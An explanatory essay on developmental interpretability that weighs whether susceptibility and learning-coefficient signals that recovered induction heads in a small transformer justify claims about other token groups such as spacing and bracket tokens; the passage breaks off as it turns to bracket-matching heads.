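# Whether success on induction heads justifies trusting developmental signals for other mechanisms

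## Developmental signals, induction heads and the inference in question

Developmental interpretability infers a neural network's internal structure from how its loss, a measure of prediction error, responds to small changes in the weights and the training data. Researchers often repeat the measurement at many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to follow structure as it forms. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Much of the experimental work comes from the research organisation Timaeus.

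The field's clearest success is with the induction circuit, a handful of components that together continue repeated text. Researchers already knew by other means how such a circuit works, and that knowledge could have contradicted the developmental signals but mostly did not. The same signals also pick out groups of tokens, such as runs of spaces and closing brackets, for which the independent evidence is much weaker or missing. Does the success with induction justify believing that real mechanisms lie behind those other groups?

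### Next-token prediction and induction heads

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or stretches of white space. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights, the millions of numbers inside the network, so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.3 for one in ten and zero for certainty.

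Much of the evidence comes from one small model design. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a transformer of about three million weights on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and lacks the multilayer perceptron layers that ordinary language models also contain. At each token, an attention head gives weight to certain earlier tokens, copies something from them, and adds the result to a running store that later layers read. Heads are labelled by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer.

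An induction head helps a model continue repeated text. Given "the cat sat down, and then the", it raises the probability of "cat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads do this together. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records, at the position of "cat", that the token before it was "the". When "the" appears again, the induction head in a later layer attends to the position with this record and raises the probability of the token there, "cat". The procedure doesn't depend on which two tokens are involved, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised common word pairs would not help.

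Induction patterns in ordinary text need a stricter definition, because many pairs of tokens repeat only because they are common. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) count a token as an induction pattern if it completes a pair already seen in the context and follows its predecessor less than 5 per cent of the time across the training text. They also exclude pairs containing certain very frequent tokens, including "the". The textbook example of a repeated "the cat" therefore would not strictly count, but a repeated surname split into two rare tokens would.

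### Testing what a component does

Researchers usually test whether a head matters by ablation, which means removing its contribution and seeing what gets worse. In the simplest version, the experimenter sets the head's output to zero and measures the change in the model's predictions. But the head's typical output may be far from zero, in which case some of the damage may come from giving later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the common alternatives, including mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output, and resample ablation, which substitutes its output on a different input.

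Ablation can also show which tokens a head helps predict. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) removed the two induction heads in the three-million-weight model one at a time and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. Removing 1:6 raised the loss most on repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters, which are common in computer code. The tokens most affected by removing 1:7 were less syntactic.

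Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's output with the saved version, and checks whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large shift suggests that the component deals with the landmark, and patching components that handle English grammar should have no effect. A patching test for induction would use the same procedure with "the cat … the" and "the dog … the".

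The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If two heads can each do a job alone, corrupting either one leaves the behaviour intact, and an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that neither head mattered. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which later components made up for about 70 per cent of the effect of the one removed, so its effect was still visible but appeared smaller. They add that a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

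Both techniques are limited in practice because someone has to decide which behaviour to test and on which prompts. Developmental signals are attractive because they depend much less on these choices. Hoogland and colleagues describe theirs as "unsupervised", meaning that it can detect a change in the network before anyone has a theory of what changed.

### The local learning coefficient

The oldest of these signals is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights near a trained solution. When the LLC is low, many weights can change, alone or together, and the loss hardly rises, whereas most changes raise it noticeably when the LLC is high.

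The exact definition of the LLC uses the volume of weight settings near the solution whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most some small tolerance. The LLC is the number of times this volume halves when the tolerance is halved once, in the limit of very small tolerances. For a single weight whose best value is zero, if the loss grows as the square of the weight, halving the tolerance narrows the acceptable range by a factor of √2. That is half a halving, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss grows as the fourth power, it is flatter near zero and the LLC is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. In a classical statistical model with *d* parameters and no redundancy, the LLC is *d*/2, but a neural network's LLC can be far below half its parameter count.

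Nobody can compute such a volume for a real network. Researchers instead estimate the coefficient by sampling weight settings near the solution, favoring those with low loss, and averaging how much their loss exceeds the solution's. They can also estimate an LLC for a single head by varying only that head's weights. The true value is unknown for transformers, so the estimates can't be calibrated against it. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ordering of their estimates more than the numbers.

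### Per-token susceptibility

An LLC is one number for a whole network or a whole head, and it carries no information about individual tokens. Susceptibilities fill that gap. Physicists use the word for how strongly a material responds to an outside field, for instance how far its magnetisation shifts when a magnet comes near. Baker and colleagues replace the field with a slight reweighting of the training data, and the magnetisation with the expected behaviour of one component. For a component *C*, a context *x* and a next token *y*, the per-token susceptibility is

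$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\,\big]$$

Here *L* is the model's average loss over all text, and ℓ is its loss on the token *y* after the context *x*. The component's loss change, φ, is the difference between the average loss and its trained value when the weights of *C* vary and all other weights stay fixed. The covariance is taken over weight settings sampled near the checkpoint.

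An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the trained model has an average loss of 3.0 and *C* is an induction head. The two tokens to follow are "cat" after "the cat … the" and the word ending "ify" in an unrelated sentence.

| Setting | Average loss | Loss change φ | Loss on "cat" | "cat" relative to average | Loss on "ify" | "ify" relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −2.0 | 2.6 | −0.5 |
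| 2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.8 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | −1.4 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 2.5 | −0.9 |

The loss change averages 0.25, so its deviations from the mean are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The relative loss on "cat" averages −1.6, with deviations −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying the corresponding deviations gives 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.06, and their mean, the covariance, is 0.035. The minus sign in the formula makes the susceptibility −0.035. The same steps for "ify" give a susceptibility of +0.0175.

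Baker and colleagues read a negative value as expression. Settings that worsen the head also worsen the prediction of "cat", more than they worsen predictions in general, as expected if the head helps to predict "cat". They read a positive value as suppression. "ify" becomes slightly more likely as the head gets worse, as if the head had been lowering its probability or raising that of a competing token.

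A token can have a positive susceptibility just because it depends on the head less than the average token does, without any suppression. For example, if a token's loss stayed at exactly 2.6 in all four settings, the head would make no difference to it. Its loss relative to the average would still fall as the average rose, giving it a susceptibility of +0.0125.

### Where the weight settings come from

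The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. SGLD starts from the checkpoint. At each step it estimates the downhill direction of the loss on a small batch of text, moves the weights a short way in that direction, and adds random noise. A further term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, more strongly the further they have moved. The weight settings reached along the way are the samples. For per-token susceptibilities, Baker and colleagues ran four such chains of 100 draws for each head, so the real calculation has 400 rows where the table has four. They name the quality of this sampling as the main limitation of their method.

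Their estimator also differs from a plain covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. Baker and colleagues compute the average of the product and the average loss change while only the head's weights move, but they take the token's average relative loss from a separate run in which every weight in the network moves. If "cat" averaged −1.4 in that run instead of the −1.6 in the table, its susceptibility would be +0.015 and the head would appear to suppress the token it predicts. Since all heads share the separate run, its effect on a given token shifts every head's value in the same direction.

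The formula is a derivative. It describes how fast the component's expected loss change would shift if *y* after *x* became slightly more common in the data. Up to scaling, this is roughly how fast the head's LLC would change. The expectation is taken over an idealised distribution of nearby weights. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts this with its own measurements, which record what a network does when training continues. It is still possible to test whether the idealised quantity is a guide to real training. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did so for induction by training models on reweighted data, and were able to speed up or delay the circuit's formation.

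### The response matrix and its principal components

A single susceptibility means little on its own, so Baker and colleagues compute susceptibilities for thousands of tokens and every head. They arrange them in a response matrix with one row for each token in its context and one column for each head. They then use principal component analysis to find directions of shared variation in this matrix. Each principal component (PC) has a score for every row and a loading for every column, and the components are ordered by how much of the variation they explain.

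A matrix small enough to solve by eye has two heads and four tokens:

| Token | Induction head | Other head |
|---|---|---|
| A word ending | 4 | 2 |
| An induction pattern | 2 | 4 |
| A word start | −3 | −3 |
| Another word start | −3 | −3 |

Most of the variation here is common to both heads. PC1 weights them equally, separates word starts from everything else, and explains about 95 per cent of the variance. PC2 is the difference between the two heads' columns. It explains the remaining 5 per cent and contrasts the word ending with the induction pattern, with no contribution from word starts. The induction head's entry for the induction pattern is positive, which taken alone would count as suppression, but it is lower than the other head's. PC2 reflects that difference, so "expression" in a principal component is relative to the other heads.

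The real matrix has a similar structure, with a dominant PC1 that is nearly uniform across heads and a small PC2 related to induction. Baker and colleagues interpret PC1 as reflecting that the model has learned where words begin and end. The all-weights term in the estimator may also contribute to PC1's uniformity.

Two later papers analyse the same table with different methods. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, feed the rows to UMAP, an algorithm that draws many-dimensional points in two or three dimensions in a way that tends to keep neighbours together, and compare the drawings at successive checkpoints. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, apply a clustering algorithm to a larger model. Both methods produce groups of tokens in context that the signal places together.

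### Component, timing and token agreement

The claim that a developmental signal "found" a known mechanism can have at least three meanings, and a signal that succeeds in one sense may not succeed in the others.

Component agreement means that the signal and the interventions pick out the same parts of the network. Baker and colleagues found this agreement for induction. In their model, PC2 loads positively on five heads (1:6, 1:7 and three in the first layer), the same five that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit.

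Timing agreement means that the signal and an independent measure change at the same point in training. Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, without using any information about induction. One stage runs from step 8,500 to step 17,000. During this stage, the two induction heads begin to attend strongly to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, which is the standard behavioural sign of an induction head.

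Token agreement is a stricter standard because it requires the signal and the interventions to single out the same individual tokens. If a head has a strongly negative susceptibility for a particular occurrence of "cat", removing the head should make that occurrence harder to predict. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation effects token by token for heads 0:0 and 1:2, on computer code and mathematics problems, and found negligible correlation. They count this in the method's favour, since a signal that merely reproduced ablation would be redundant. That is reasonable, but a signal unrelated to what the head does for a token would also produce negligible correlation, so the comparison cannot distinguish new information from noise. It also leaves out the most interesting case, the induction circuit, since neither head belongs to it.

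The distinction matters most for token groups. A group is a claim about tokens, whereas the well-known successes are about components and timing.

### The inference

The argument from induction to the other groups can be set out in three lines.

1. In a small transformer, developmental signals recovered the induction circuit, whose existence rests on independent evidence.
2. The same signals single out groups of tokens for spaces and for delimiters such as closing brackets.
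3. Therefore those groups probably reflect real mechanisms in the model.

Line 3 does not follow without a further premise, that whatever made the signal track a mechanism in the case of induction is also at work for spaces and brackets. Success on one known case is little evidence for that premise. The inference is not foolish, though, because scientists routinely check an instrument on a known sample before using it on an unknown one. *Embryology* also cites a close precedent in genetics, where biologists assign genes to a common pathway because their activity rises and falls together.

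Token groups could also come from patterns in the text itself. Gordon and colleagues show mathematically that a token's susceptibility is a sum over patterns in the data. Each term multiplies how strongly the token follows a pattern, which depends only on the text, by the model's response to that pattern. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will therefore tend to lie close together. Gordon and colleagues argue that a distinct cluster also needs a strong response from the model, and they take clusters to reflect internal structure that formed during training. They call this a "candidate explanation" of a given cluster, which seems suitably cautious. A strong response to runs of spaces shows that the model's losses on such tokens depend on its weights in a characteristic way, but it doesn't show what computation, if any, is specific to them.

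How much the conclusion claims depends on what "real mechanisms" means. On a weak reading, it means that the network responds to these tokens in a coherent way, which adds little to what the susceptibilities already measured. On a stronger reading, it means that the network contains a computation dedicated to these tokens, one that an experimenter could trace and disrupt. Induction heads satisfy the stronger reading because their mechanism depends on a few identifiable heads. But a mechanism can also be spread over so many components that removing any one changes little. *Embryology* allows for this with spaces, where it describes the structure as "possibly spread across many attention heads". If that is right, the structure for spaces lacks the localisation that made induction heads easy to check.

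### Candidates and evidence

*Embryology* moves from induction to new structure between two consecutive sections. In the first, Wang and colleagues show that the drawing thickens as the induction circuit forms and that induction patterns separate from other tokens. They begin the next by noting that a known structure is visible in this way, and propose to investigate other large changes in the drawing as "candidates for new internal computational structures". In the most conspicuous change, a group of spacing tokens splits away from the main body and later rejoins it as a protrusion, the "spacing fin". They write at the end of that section that they lack "a complete mechanistic explanation" of the fin, and in their discussion they suggest it as a target for mechanistic analysis.

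Up to this point, the paper calls the fin a "candidate", and its reasoning is hard to fault. In the conclusion, however, it says the appearance of the induction circuit "validates our approach" and describes the fin as a discovery of previously unknown structure for counting spaces. The paper reports no ablation or patching of the fin between these two descriptions, so the stronger claim rests on the success with induction.

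Two uses of the signal have been conflated here. The first is to propose candidate mechanisms for experimenters to investigate. For this, the signal only has to beat choosing candidates at random, and one that was right one time in five would still save a great deal of work. The second is to treat the signal as evidence that a mechanism exists, without investigating further. This requires knowing how often the signal appears when there is no mechanism.

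Circuit researchers divide their work in a similar way. Heimersheim and Nanda separate exploratory patching, which sweeps over components to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which tests whether a proposed circuit accounts for the behaviour. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) put the point in terms of causal inference: observations support claims of association, interventions support claims about what an edit changes under the conditions tested, and observations alone do not justify the second kind of claim. They complain that interpretability research often reports associations in causal language.

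Susceptibilities fit this scheme awkwardly. The sampler alters a head's weights and records the effect on the losses, so the entries of the response matrix are more than correlations between observed activations. But the alterations are small and random, and they are the same whatever mechanism is being studied. Token groups are identified only afterwards, as patterns in the matrix, and no step disrupts the supposed space-counter to test whether counting fails. An ablation that damaged predictions deep in a run of spaces but not predictions of other tokens would be much stronger evidence, though if the mechanism is spread across many heads, no single head may be the right thing to remove.

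## The induction circuit: what agreed with what

Researchers have compared developmental signals with independent evidence most thoroughly in Hoogland and colleagues' three-million-weight transformer. For its induction circuit, they compared components, timing and tokens, and some comparisons succeeded more than others. A later experiment used a developmental signal to change which circuits formed.

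### The model and its training stages

The model has 16 attention heads and reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, a tenth as many as the one it derives from, so the tokenizer splits most words into pieces. Baker and colleagues give the example of "wavelength", which becomes "wa", "vel" and "ength". A single repeated word can then contain several induction patterns, so the model has many occasions to use an induction circuit.

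Training ran for 50,000 steps. Researchers also trained three more copies with different starting weights and a different order of training data, and they refer to the four models as seeds. Unless stated otherwise, head numbers below are for seed 1. Hoogland and colleagues divided its training into five stages:

| Stage | Approximate steps | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Common pairs of tokens |
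| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Longer common sequences, some with gaps |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads begin to form |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | Not determined |

The stage boundaries come from the LLC curve, but the stages are described using other measurements. LM5 takes up two thirds of training, yet nobody has established what mainly changes during it. So even in this very small and well-studied model, a developmental signal can show a clear boundary without any known mechanism to explain it.

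### How researchers first identified the heads

Hoogland and colleagues identified the circuit's heads by their attention patterns, using two scores from Olsson and colleagues. The previous-token score measures attention to the previous token, and the prefix-matching score measures the attention typical of an induction head. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 qualified as previous-token heads, and 1:6 and 1:7 as induction heads. Neither score uses the loss, so LLC or susceptibility results could easily have disagreed with them.

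Wang and colleagues added evidence from ablation in their 2024 study of attention heads. They replaced each head's output with its average and searched 100,000 samples of text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program then checked each token, in order, for an induction pattern, a closing bracket or something similar, a common sequence with a gap in it, and a common unbroken sequence. A token counted as an induction pattern only if the head was also attending to the appropriate token. Each head received the label that explained the largest share of its tokens, even if that share was well under half. Wang and colleagues also inspected examples by hand, and they acknowledge that a pattern missing from their list could account for the remaining tokens.

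Most of the other heads help with common sequences, which Wang and colleagues call multigrams, so they named these multigram heads. The exception is head 0:5, which they named the "current-token head" because it attends almost entirely to the current token. They wrote that they did not yet fully understand its role.

These labels describe only the finished model. At step 8,500, heads 0:1 and 0:4 were still simple predictors of common sequences, and they became previous-token heads later.

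### Component agreement

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their text collections, computed per-token susceptibilities at the end of training, and ran a separate principal component analysis for each layer. The second component (PC2) has positive loadings on heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0 and on heads 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1, and negative loadings on the other eleven heads across the two layers. In both layers, the tokens with the highest PC2 scores are mainly word endings, and those with the lowest are mainly induction patterns.

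PC2 would have put some heads on each side of zero whatever the model had learned. PC1 is nearly uniform across heads, and principal components are perpendicular, so the PC2 loadings within a layer must add up to roughly zero. For example, if the two induction heads in layer 1 each had a loading of 0.6, the other six would have to average −0.2. The finding is that PC2 separated the heads that earlier work had placed in the induction circuit from nearly all the rest.

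The other seeds make this more impressive, because the same roles fall to different heads:

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Baker and colleagues report that the positive loadings pick out the right heads in all four seeds. A head's number is arbitrary, so a method that merely favoured certain positions in the network would have failed on at least some of the seeds.

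#### How small PC2 is

After each head's column is rescaled to a variance of one, PC1 explains 95.34 per cent of the variance in layer 0 and 99.14 per cent in layer 1, while PC2 explains 1.83 and 0.39 per cent. The induction circuit appears in the small differences between heads that remain after setting aside their almost identical response.

A small component can still be real, but measurement errors can create or distort it more easily than they can a large one. Baker and colleagues drew their tokens ten times and the loadings barely changed, which rules out an accident in the choice of tokens. It does little to rule out errors in the sampling of weights, because every draw used the same sampled weight settings for each head. The four seeds are better evidence against such errors, because a sampling error would have had to favour the correct heads in four separately trained models.

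#### Whether the current-token head belonged to the circuit

Baker and colleagues credit the 2024 study with identifying all five heads as parts of the induction circuit. But that study's description of the circuit lists only previous-token heads and induction heads, and it treats 0:5 separately as a head of uncertain function. In *Embryology*, Wang and colleagues note that PC2 picks out the heads expected from the idealised circuit "together with the current-token attention head", and then explicitly define the induction circuit to include that head.

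The independent evidence therefore covers four of the five heads. The fifth, the current-token head 0:5, joined the definition after PC2 had grouped it with the others, so counting it as a correct answer would be circular. The grouping might still be a discovery, since the current-token head falls on the same side in all four seeds, which needs some explanation. But the clearest interaction the 2024 study describes for 0:5 is with the multigram heads of layer 1, which PC2 places on the opposite side. Patching the output of 0:5 into the induction heads on repeated text would directly test whether they use it.

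#### The choice of how to process the matrix

Baker and colleagues subtract each head's mean susceptibility and divide by its standard deviation before looking for principal components. Without the division, a head whose susceptibilities vary three times as much as another's would contribute nine times as much variance, and the leading components would mostly describe the most variable heads. Wang and Murfet report that the induction signature remains without this step but is less clear. The heads in layer 0 then load positively on PC2 and those in layer 1 negatively.

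Besides standardisation, the choice to analyse layers together or separately probably matters. In *Embryology*, Wang and colleagues also standardised each head but put all 16 in a single matrix, and PC2 again divided the heads largely by layer. Within layer 0, the previous-token and current-token heads had the highest loadings, and within layer 1, the induction heads had the least negative. The other seeds showed the same arrangement. So the ranking of heads within each layer is robust, but the rule that circuit heads are positive and all others negative holds only when each layer is analysed separately. An analyst who had only the combined version and had never heard of induction heads might reasonably have read PC2 as a contrast between early and late layers.

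#### A second analysis, over training

Baker and colleagues also ran a check across all of training. They measured each head's susceptibility to entire text collections, such as legal opinions or computer code, at 29 checkpoints from step 0 to step 49,900. Each row of the new matrix is one collection at one checkpoint, and each column is one of the 16 heads. The first three components explain 85.78, 10.76 and 1.63 per cent of the variance.

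PC1 is again uniform. PC2 has a strong positive loading on 0:1 and negative loadings on 1:0 to 1:5, the multigram heads of layer 1. PC3 has strong negative loadings on 1:6, 1:7, 0:2 and 0:7, and positive loadings on 0:0 and 0:5. Baker and colleagues see broad agreement with their main result, which is fair for layer 1, where the multigram heads and the induction heads load on different components. However, the five-head circuit does not reappear. Its members are split between PC2 and PC3, the current-token head and the induction heads have loadings of opposite sign on PC3, and 0:4 is not prominent in either component.

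The two analyses are not fully independent either. A head's susceptibility to a collection is the average of its per-token susceptibilities over that collection, as Baker and colleagues point out, so we would expect some resemblance.

#### Evidence from the LLC

Components also agreed when measured a different way, with the LLC. Wang and colleagues estimated an LLC for each head throughout training and grouped the resulting curves by similarity with a standard clustering algorithm. In both layers, the groups matched the types of head identified from attention and ablation. Those types separate previous-token heads from the current-token head, so the LLC curves don't support grouping 0:5 with 0:1 and 0:4.

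### Timing agreement

The natural measure for timing is the average susceptibility over all induction patterns. In *Embryology*, Wang and colleagues compare it with three measures from earlier work. The prefix-matching score is computed from attention. The in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th, so it falls as the model makes better use of earlier text. K-composition is computed from the weights alone and measures how much a later head uses an earlier head's output to determine where it attends.

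| Measure | When it changes |
|---|---|
| Induction susceptibility | Small and negative until about step 2,000, then a slow rise that becomes fast shortly before step 10,000 |
| K-composition of previous-token and induction heads | Gradual rise from about step 2,000, with a change of slope near step 8,500 |
| Prefix-matching and in-context learning scores | Mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000 |

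The resemblance to K-composition is more interesting because both begin to change at about step 2,000, well before the induction heads show their characteristic attention pattern. This would make sense if the connections between heads form before the behaviour that depends on them.

Over the same period, between steps 9,000 and 17,500, PC2's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent, and these tokens separated from the others in the UMAP plots. The share is calculated directly from the susceptibilities, so the separation is not just an artefact of how UMAP arranges points.

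The match is only approximate, though. The 2024 study found that connections between the multigram heads of the two layers also begin to strengthen during LM4, as part of what it calls a multigram circuit, so a signal that changed in LM4 could be responding to either development. This signal is tied to induction because it is an average over induction patterns specifically.

The rise is also not limited to the induction heads. Wang and Murfet note that once the circuit has formed, every head, including the induction heads, has a positive average susceptibility to induction patterns, which indicates suppression. Only the size of the response differs between heads. For induction tokens in patent documents, Baker and colleagues found a clear upward shift in the multigram heads of layer 1 and a smaller one in head 1:6. The rise therefore reflects a change in how the whole network responds to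 repeated text.

The LLC gives a finer test of timing. When Wang and colleagues estimated each induction head's LLC on computer code, the curve for head 1:7 turned and peaked several thousand steps before the curve for head 1:6. This suggested that the heads had formed one after the other, so they removed each head in turn and tracked the in-context learning score with only the other in place. Each time, the score fell when the remaining head's LLC peaked. The LLC had distinguished two heads with the same label, and removing them confirmed the order in which they formed. No one has published an equally precise check for susceptibilities in this model.

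### Token agreement

The comparison of individual tokens rests on much less evidence. Baker and colleagues report negligible correlations between susceptibilities and ablation effects for heads 0:0 and 1:2. They also show a legal text in which repeated phrases stand out in the susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in the effects of ablating it.

A related test of all 16 heads gave the same result. Other researchers classify parts of a network as promoting or suppressing a token by multiplying the weights through which a head writes its output by the weights that turn the network's final state into predictions. If a negative susceptibility means that a head promotes a token, the two measures should be related. Baker and colleagues averaged the susceptibilities for each token and found almost no relationship in any head, and the slopes differed in sign across heads, so they conclude that the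 hypothesis is false.

Susceptibility and ablation could differ even if both were accurate. Suppose a head has a single weight, and moving it a distance *v* from its trained value changes the average loss by 0.1*v*², the loss on token P by 0.1*v*² + 0.2*v*, and the loss on token Q by 0.1*v*² − 0.2*v*. If the sampler visits −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the positive and negative values cancel in the covariance, and both tokens have a susceptibility of exactly zero. If removing the head sets *v* to 3, the loss rises by 1.5 on P and 0.3 on Q, so the ablation effects differ by a factor of five even though the susceptibilities are identical.

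In this example, susceptibility depends on how sharply a token's loss curves around the trained weights, while ablation depends on the loss after one large move in one direction. Real loss surfaces are less symmetrical, but the same difference could weaken the correlation in a real head.

If that explanation is right, susceptibilities contain information about individual tokens that ablation misses, so ablation cannot confirm that information. The explanation also makes it harder to say that a head with a negative susceptibility for a token "helps to predict" it, because removing the head may not make the model particularly worse at predicting that token.

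The less favourable explanation is that susceptibilities for single tokens are mostly noise and become informative only when averaged over many tokens. This would not undermine the results for PC2 and timing, which both use thousands of tokens, but it would cast more doubt on which tokens belong in small groups. Baker and colleagues did find that average per-token susceptibilities correlate at 0.958 with the susceptibilities for whole text collections, with a slope of 9.8 where theory predicts 10. But this compares one estimate of susceptibility with another, and averaging would cancel most of the noise in individual tokens. A third possibility is that zero ablation is the noisier measure.

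The missing comparison for 1:6 and 1:7 on induction patterns would help to decide between these explanations. For induction, the agreement is about a category of tokens. Removing an induction head does the most harm to induction patterns, according to the 2024 study, and induction patterns also dominate the negative end of PC2. Wang and Murfet illustrate the PC2 result with a passage about an enzyme, cytosolic phospholipase A2alpha, coloured by PC2 score. The most strongly negative stretches are rare biological terms, and only from their second appearance onwards. PC2 therefore matches the textual definition of an induction pattern in this passage, but the example doesn't show whether the most negative tokens are also the ones that depend most on the induction heads.

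### The retraining test

All the evidence so far comes from comparing existing measurements with each other. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet instead used PC2 to choose a change in the training data, then checked whether the circuit responded as predicted.

They start from the fact that susceptibilities are derivatives. Let *dh* be a small change in the weight given to each token in the data, and *dμ* the resulting change in the expected loss change of each head. If the matrix χ has heads as rows and tokens as columns, then

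$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad \chi = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{T}$$

The second equation splits χ into independent pairs. Each *u* is a pattern over heads, each *v* is a pattern over tokens, and σ is the strength of the link between them. Reweighting the data along *v*₂ moves the heads only along *u*₂. The smallest reweighting that produces the change *u*₂ is *v*₂/σ₂. If *u*₂ represents the induction circuit, then reweighting tokens by their PC2 scores should strengthen or weaken it.

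Wang and Murfet applied a simplified version of this. They multiplied the training-loss weight of tokens with a PC2 score below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens with a score above 0 kept their normal weight, and those in between received an intermediate weight. For example, a token with a score of −1 had half its usual weight in the 0x condition and 2.5 times its usual weight in the 4x condition. The exact formula would also have changed the weights of tokens with positive scores, in the opposite direction.

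They trained four new models in each condition, 16 in all. Measuring susceptibilities for the training data took about 500 times the computation needed to train the model once, so they measured only enough text for about 4,000 steps and repeated it up to about step 20,000. The 1x models used the same repeated text, so repetition cannot explain differences between the conditions.

The outcome measures were the prefix-matching and previous-token scores, which do not depend on susceptibilities. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form in the 0x models. In the 2x and 4x models, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores than in the 1x models. Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. The number of induction heads also increased with the weighting. The 1x models had one or occasionally two, and the 4x models often had three.

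This is the strongest evidence linking PC2 to induction. The experiment tested a directional prediction that it could have contradicted, and the independent scores responded in the predicted order. The result also goes beyond the linear theory, which covers only very small changes in the data and makes no prediction about attention. The heads' attention also changed, which supports identifying *u*₂ with the circuit.

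The result is weaker evidence that susceptibilities were needed. Induction heads form because they help predict repeated sequences, so withholding most induction patterns from training would probably prevent the heads from forming, however the patterns were found. They can be found without a model, using a textual definition: a repeated pair of tokens that is not a common one. Wang and Murfet did not train models on data reweighted by that definition, which would have shown whether PC2 adds anything to a simple search for repeated text. They also did not train models with the same number of randomly chosen tokens reweighted, which would have shown whether the choice of tokens mattered.

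The intervention also affected more than induction. In the 0x model that Wang and Murfet examined, the average susceptibilities to induction patterns nearly vanished, but those for parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. The 0x model also had the highest loss on ordinary text of the four conditions. Some of these effects are unavoidable, because a model without induction heads has to predict repeated text in other ways. Strengthening the circuit also increased the loss, and both the 2x and the 4x model ended with a higher loss than the 1x model.

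The variance explained by PC2 tracked the circuit less well than the attention scores did. In the first model of each condition, PC2 explained 0.98 per cent of the variance for 0x, 2.96 for 1x, 2.88 for 2x and 2.16 for 4x. The low figure for 0x is consistent with the absence of the circuit. But PC2 explained less variance at 4x than at 1x, even though induction was generally stronger in the 4x models. A large PC2 may show that a circuit of this kind exists, but its size is a poor guide to the circuit's strength.

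### Which claims the evidence validates

Three claims have solid support in this model. PC2 separates the previous-token and induction heads from the multigram heads in all four seeds when each layer is analysed separately with standardised heads. Induction susceptibility rises while the circuit is forming, as measured by attention scores and K-composition. Changing the training weight of tokens with strongly negative PC2 scores prevents, hastens or strengthens the formation of induction heads.

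The current-token head's membership in the circuit is still a hypothesis. The idea that a susceptibility identifies which individual tokens depend on a head is also still a hypothesis, and the available comparisons did not support it.

Researchers also relied on prior knowledge of induction to interpret the signal. They had a list of heads to compare with the loadings, a definition of the relevant tokens and scores for judging the retrained models. Without these, they would have had little reason to link a component that explained 0.39 per cent of the variance in layer 1 to a circuit.

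## Bracket matching in small transformers

Closing brackets allow a second comparison in the three-million-weight model, because ablations had linked three of its attention heads to bracket-like patterns before anyone computed a susceptibility. The two methods agree less here than they did for induction. Wang and Murfet also studied parentheses in networks trained only to check whether a string is correctly nested. They changed which rule the networks learned, but one of their two interventions worked for a reason they hadn't predicted.

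### How ablation identified the bracket heads

In their 2024 study of attention heads, Wang and colleagues counted a token as bracket-like if it closed something opened earlier in the text and everything in between was correctly nested. Their definition of a bracket was broad. It included parentheses, quotation marks and the asterisks around bold text, but also pairs of words such as "neither … nor" and questions that begin with "Why" and end with a question mark. They labelled three heads as bracket heads:

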